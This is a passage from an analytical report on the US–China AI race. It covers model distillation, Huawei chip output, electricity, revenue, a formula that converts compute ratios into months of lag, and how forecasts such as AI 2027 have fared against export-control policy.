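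It is much harder to show how far distillation helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace the main stage of training, but it could still have been valuable in post-training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model substantially. When DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, their scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply.

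Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3's success. His best argument is that a developer cannot copy a whole training system by collecting another model's answers. It still has to build practice tasks, run them on thousands of chips and combine the results. But he also points to research showing simple ways to extract a closed model's reasoning, which would be more useful to a competitor than its final answers. Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies catch up faster on particular skills, but there is little public evidence that they would be far behind without it.

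### What a small gap can hide

Public tests cover only public models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and Lambert is fairly confident that the unreleased models at the two leading American companies are well ahead of those at Z.ai and Moonshot. Private models matter most if companies use them to speed up their own research, since competitors could not see the benefit until later.

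Chinese models may also be good at a narrower range of tasks. Z.ai's main models have handled only text, and Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 has a smaller range than its American rivals, partly because Z.ai's models are not yet as widely used, so it can concentrate on the most valuable uses. This may not matter to a customer who wants a programming assistant, but if a model is narrower, its average score on programming tests will overstate how good it is at everything else.

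A shortage of chips reduces experiments more than it reduces finished models. If a company has 10,000 chips and needs 8,000 to serve customers and train its next model, it has 2,000 left for trying new ideas. A rival with 50,000 chips and the same needs would have 42,000 left, 21 times as many, although it owns only five times as many in total. In practice the rival will have more customers and train larger models, so the difference will be smaller. Still, a company with few spare chips has good reason to copy ideas that have worked elsewhere.

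Serving customers also takes many chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and just storing them at one byte each fills the memory of 35 H100s. More compact storage could halve that number, but each extra group of users needs another set of chips. Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to subscribers of its programming service. Anyone could download the weights later, but few people own enough hardware to run them.

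More customers may eventually lead to better models too. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on their users' feedback. A company that publishes its weights gets much less of this feedback, because many of its users run the model elsewhere.

### Money

American developers have much more income to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese companies sell consumer apps, access to models, and services for businesses and governments. They also collect licence fees and use AI to attract customers to their cloud and advertising businesses. The income from attracting those customers is hard to measure, so the estimate may miss some of what AI is worth to a company such as Alibaba.

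Low prices explain part of the gap. When K3 came out, it cost 40% less to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, though the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Low prices attract customers but leave the developer with less to invest.

Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. Lambert cites a report that revenue has since reached an annual rate of $1 billion. In July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. At that valuation, it can raise a lot of money by selling shares, so low revenue need not limit it unless investors lose their enthusiasm.

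Spending plans differ even more than valuations. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's owner, Alphabet, planned $175 billion to $185 billion. A year earlier Alibaba had promised at least 380 billion yuan, or about $54 billion, over three years for AI and cloud computing. Amazon planned to spend almost four times as much in one year as Alibaba had promised over three. This comparison exaggerates the gap in AI spending, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and Alibaba has since considered spending more, but the gap is still large.

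More money would not let Chinese companies close this gap quickly. They can pay higher salaries and rent more chips abroad where the rules still allow it, but spending more on chips inside China would mostly raise prices because chips there are already scarce. Money would matter more if Huawei's production grew or the United States relaxed its controls, because American companies could then outbid Chinese ones for the same equipment.

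### Can electricity make up for missing chips?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. Some American data centres wait years for a grid connection. Some people therefore argue that China could use its plentiful power to compensate for weaker chips.

Power is not the main limit on Chinese AI. If each of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they would use 3 gigawatts. China installed 315 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025. Solar panels produce perhaps a seventh of their rated output on average, so these would supply about 45 gigawatts, 15 times what the chips need. The power is not always where it is needed, and some Chinese cities have built data centres without enough grid capacity, but these are planning problems.

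Plentiful electricity helps China use inferior chips. Huawei's chips need more power than Nvidia's newest ones for the same work, but a company with cheap power can accept this, and can also keep old chips running longer. The saving is modest, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip and its equipment cost $30,000, four years of free electricity would save only about $4,000.

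Extra electricity would offset China's chip shortage only by letting the country use chips that it would otherwise leave idle.

China's electricity advantage could matter more if a power shortage left American chips idle, but the shortage would have to be very severe to cancel the American lead. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, so even with half of its chips idle, it would still have more than three times as much as China. American companies can also build data centers in other countries that have spare power. Electricity could give China a real advantage in the 2030s, but only if Chinese factories can make enough chips by then to use it.

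## How do forecasts of AI competition use these assessments, and how have they fared?

Forecasters often use a judgement about China's chips to estimate how many months Chinese AI will trail American AI. People then use that estimate to argue about export controls and about whether American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Recent forecasts have mostly been right that China would stay behind in compute and close behind in models, but they have been less accurate about what governments would do.

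### From chips to months

The simplest conversion uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model with half the chips, its effective compute has doubled. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year, and a follower has R times less. The follower is now where the leader was some time ago, and the lag is the time the leader took to grow R-fold:

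*lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g*

If the leader grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth as much is one year behind, and a follower with a hundredth as much is only two years behind.

Current growth estimates imply a similar lag. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that the compute needed for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) expects the leading AI company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. These figures cover only hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. If that is right, effective compute grows each year by the square of each figure, or about 18-fold, 12-fold and ninefold. A tenfold disadvantage then means a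 lag of 10, 11 or 13 months, respectively.

Estimates of R vary much more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) counts only the chips each country owns and projects a ratio of more than 20 for 2026.

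| Source | What it compares | American advantage | Lag at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | National totals, 2024 | 5 times | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Compute installed in each country | 7.2 times | 10 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | National totals | 10 times | 11 months |
| King | Compute each country owns, 2026 | More than 20 times | More than 14 months |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | 26 times | 16 months |

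Because the formula uses logarithms, estimates of compute that differ fivefold produce estimates of time that differ only twofold. Analysts who disagree widely about Huawei can therefore still make similar forecasts about Chinese models.

Most of the measured gaps between Chinese and American models are three to eight months, shorter than any of these lags. At 12-fold annual growth, the formula would predict gaps of that length if Chinese developers had only two to five times less effective compute.

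One reason is that models are trained by companies, not countries. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train leading models. A national chip shortage may therefore hardly show in a comparison of the best models. The formula also ignores the advantages of following, since it assumes that a follower has to repeat all the leader's work.

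The formula assumes that new algorithms reach the follower immediately. If they arrive six months late, and algorithms account for half of progress, the lag grows by about three months.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much the lead is worth. If AI began to speed up its own development and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage in effective compute would mean a lag of only six months, but the leader could do much more in six months than it can today.

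### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which a small American forecasting group published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to use this kind of reasoning. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In this scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

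China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their discoveries, and more than 80% of new chips go to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

The scenario's compute supplement, by Dean, keeps China's share of world compute roughly constant through 2027 but has China devote 90% of it to developing the most advanced AI. According to *Why America Wins*, this concentration would give a single Chinese project about 10% of the world's compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which implies a Chinese lag of two to three months at 12-fold growth. The scenario's own range is slightly longer, at three to six months.

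The estimate of China's share of compute was about right for 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, out of roughly 20 million worldwide, or 14%, with a range from 9% to 24%.

The forecast of China's share may be too high for 2026. Dean expected the world to produce 25 million H100-equivalents that year, so China would need about 3 million of them to keep its share. Huawei will make less than a million, and Beijing kept out most of the Nvidia H200s that Washington was willing to allow. Other Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and foreign data centres would have to supply the other 2 million. Nvidia alone is on course to make 23 million, so world production will probably exceed Dean's estimate, and China would then need more than 3 million.

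A LessWrong post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, criticised the supplement for ignoring Chinese chip production and argued that Huawei's large systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years. Dean's model of world production focuses on Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, but the estimate of China's share allows for domestic chips. The post also set cost aside. Even if Huawei's systems were excellent, it would have to build many of them to change the forecast much.

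The scenario's six-month lag has been about right so far. American officials measured a six-month gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, though the scenario's figure is for the lag behind OpenBrain's best models, including private ones.

But the political forecast was wrong. China's leading developers are still separate companies that compete with one another. Chan (2026) told Congress in April that artificial general intelligence was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that China's leader would by then have decided to commit everything to it. The gap is as small as the scenario predicted, but without the national project that was supposed to keep it small. Efficient training and the advantages of following seem to be the reason instead. If so, pooling the country's chips might narrow the gap further, although it could also end the competition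 that helped Chinese developers catch up.

AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025, a period before most of the scenario's events involving China. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while compute grew mostly on schedule. The group had expected OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading AI company, to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but it puts the actual leader's margin at zero to two months.

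### Forecasts about chips

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an essay for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) expected Chinese hardware to stay at least one generation behind, and Chinese developers to be at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. They thought this could change if the export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time. They disagreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said in July 2025 that China was "right behind us" in AI computing.

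The main forecast has held up well, but the trend the forecasters described in memory bandwidth has not. They found that the best Western chip's lead in raw speed had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. Chinese chips' memory bandwidth was also growing faster than that of Western chips, and they thought the next generation might catch up, though they warned that controls on high-bandwidth memory stood in the way. Those controls broke the trend. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C, and that the better 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

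McGuire's analysis followed in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales. McGuire gave two scenarios for Huawei's output, and Epoch AI has since made its own estimates.

| | McGuire's median case | McGuire's high case | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
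| Share of Nvidia's compute output, 2026 | Under 3% | 4% | 3.8% |

Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire's median case assumed, largely because it had stockpiled Taiwanese processor dies and Korean memory. McGuire knew about the dies but could not tell how many were left. The error hardly affects McGuire's conclusion, because Huawei remains far behind Nvidia even at the higher output. Huawei can use the stockpile only once, so its growth in 2025 is a poor guide to later years.

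McGuire also considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each have received 750,000, enough for a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating. This was a warning about what the new policy might allow, not a prediction. Very few of the chips arrived. McGuire had called Beijing's earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but Beijing kept refusing after Washington offered better ones, so it probably wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

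The analysis gave little weight to compute abroad. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Two weeks before the H200 announcement, Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia. By August 2026 Chinese cloud companies were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). These reports do not contradict McGuire's claim about ownership, because companies can train on chips they rent. But King estimates that rented American compute, which a count of Chinese-owned chips would leave out, could already be adding more than 60% to China's total.

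The Institute for Progress did count compute abroad, but the November 2026 rule has cast doubt on its projection of 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told its Southeast Asian partners it is temporarily suspending shipments.

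If the projection fails, the reason will be a change in American policy. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that officials could already limit remote access by attaching conditions to chip exports, but had not done so, probably because they saw no imminent threat. Anyone projecting overseas compute was therefore assuming that Washington would continue to tolerate this access.

Even so, losing this compute might not set Chinese models back very far. One estimate is that rented chips supply 30% of Chinese companies' compute. If so, losing all of them would lengthen the lag by less than two months, assuming 12-fold annual growth. A start-up that rents nearly all its compute would be set back much more.

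| Forecast | What has happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| China has 12% of world compute and is six months behind in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | About right | None yet |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Developers still compete | Chinese policy |
| China does not overtake the West in compute this decade (Blablová and Rahman) | On course | None yet |
| Huawei makes 400,000 AI chips in 2025 (McGuire, median case) | About 800,000 | Stockpiles |
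| Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027 (Institute for Progress) | In doubt | American policy |

*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) reviews a widely read 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The essay's clearest error was predicting that open-weight models would fade. Instead, Chinese developers found ways to train strong models cheaply and released them for free.

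Some forecasts have also been too favourable to China. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that a Chinese model would rank first in Arena's user votes. That had not happened when the forecast's page was last updated, although Moonshot's K3 led the separate web design ranking.

### Why timing matters

The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to come in 2027 and 2028. China cannot build an advanced chip industry by then, so its researchers, power stations and factories would not make up for its shortage of chips. The group accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. It thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls are weakly enforced. Strict enforcement, extended to components for chipmaking tools, might delay this to the late 2030s.

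This argument depends on compute mattering much more than talent. *Why America Wins* supports it with a thought experiment in which AI multiplies the number of excellent researchers by 1,000 but progress speeds up only 25-fold, because there are too few chips for their experiments. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers" on that scale. The numbers do not really support this, because if progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, they imply that four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast. The group's other replies, that algorithms leak quickly between countries and that American companies recruit from the whole world, are better.

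If decisive AI comes later, the slower-moving limits have time to matter:

- **Lithography.** *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with a later date, starts with China 15 years behind but has it push much harder to build its own machines once it sees how far its chips are falling behind.
- **Electricity.** The AI Futures Project thinks American companies can find enough power for 2027 and 2028, but that a later date would favour China.
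- **Adoption.** The weakness in spreading technology that Jeffrey Ding describes would have time to hold China back, unless Beijing's push to use AI widely corrects it.
- **Economic growth.** An extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy only 3% larger after three years, but 22% larger after 20.

More time would probably bring China better chips but also a smaller workforce. The economists who project China's growth from its neighbours' history expect the American economy to be growing faster than China's by 2034. If AI develops slowly, China's prospects could therefore be better or worse than they look today, depending on whether chips or people turn out to be harder to replace.

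Forecasts of when decisive AI will arrive also keep changing. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that, at the pace seen so far, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It expected training compute and human labour to grow more slowly, so it moved this period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward the date by which its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees a 50% chance of automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group counts coding as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again.

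If these dates are right, chips would matter most. But Chinese chipmaking could start to improve quickly around then, so a delay of three or four years, which is well within the range of reasonable forecasts, could make today's chip estimates a poor guide to the outcome.

### The argument over export controls

Supporters of the controls base their case on the size of the American lead. McGuire considers computing power the only part of AI in which China does not equal or surpass the United States, and finds "no strategic rationale for giving it away". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. It also argues that they have limited time to secure their position. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement could preserve a strong American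 lead until 2035 or later, while weak enforcement could let it shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It notes that the agency in charge has a budget of only $200 million.

Opponents of the controls often assume a smaller American lead. They argue that if Huawei is nearly as good as Nvidia, the controls reduce American companies' sales and achieve little. McGuire reports that this belief about Huawei was part of the reason for allowing H200 sales. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a case for leaving cloud rentals open that does not depend on Huawei's strength. Rentals let Washington see what Chinese companies are doing, keep those companies as customers of American technology, and leave Washington something to restrict later.

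Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. These commercial interests are a reason to check their numbers, but do not make them wrong. Huang's claim that China is close behind fits the performance of Chinese models much better than it fits Chinese chip production.

The same sale can look huge or modest depending on the measure. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China at least two to three years of progress in domestic chip supply. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate, the sale would also roughly double Chinese companies' compute. By the lag formula, that would bring their models only three to four months closer to the leaders. A few months could be decisive if AI is about to transform military power. Otherwise, the larger effect might be on how many customers Chinese companies can serve.

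Officials have also begun to use the language of short AI timelines. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as protecting "super intelligence" chips, although the same chips also run ordinary chatbots.

### Can American companies afford to slow down?

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both and argues that the race narrative benefits the companies that promote it.

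Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures would not make the United States lose the race, citing a tenfold and growing American advantage in compute. The lag formula gives this some support. If safety work took 10% of American companies' compute, a tenfold advantage would become ninefold, and the lead would shrink by about two weeks.

A pause would reduce the American lead much more. If American companies stopped training models for six months while Chinese ones kept going, a seven-month lead could shrink to one month. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. It might also be temporary. If American companies continued buying chips during the pause, they would keep their advantage in compute and should gradually regain their lead in models once training resumed. But regaining it would help little if a Chinese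 company had already reached some decisive capability.

The size of the lead therefore does not determine whether to slow down. The same tenfold advantage allows plenty of time for testing and security, but not for a long pause that only one country observes. A shared pause would depend much less on the lead. The AI Futures Project says it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on how to develop AI responsibly, but it supports strict chip controls if they do not.

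Theft can also shorten a lead. In *AI 2027*, China gets its most important model by stealing it, which no one could have predicted from calculations about chips. Companies that slow down to improve their security could therefore keep a longer lead than companies that hurry and have their best model stolen.

### The cost of being wrong

Overrating China can lead American companies and officials to skip safety tests because they think they have no time, and can push both countries into a race that neither needs. It can also weaken support for export controls by persuading officials that the controls have already failed. Japan caused similar alarm in the 1980s, when it looked unstoppable, but its economy stagnated soon afterward.

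Underestimating China has its own dangers. American officials might plan a pause longer than their lead, neglect the security of their best models, or see no need to negotiate because they expect to win. They might also assume China's chip shortage is permanent, and find in the 2030s that export controls no longer work.

An overestimate of Chinese AI may be harder to correct than an underestimate. People who had dismissed Chinese AI learned they were wrong within days of DeepSeek releasing R1. But someone who believes that China has a secret project close to superintelligence can go on believing it for years, because they would expect a secret project to leave no evidence.
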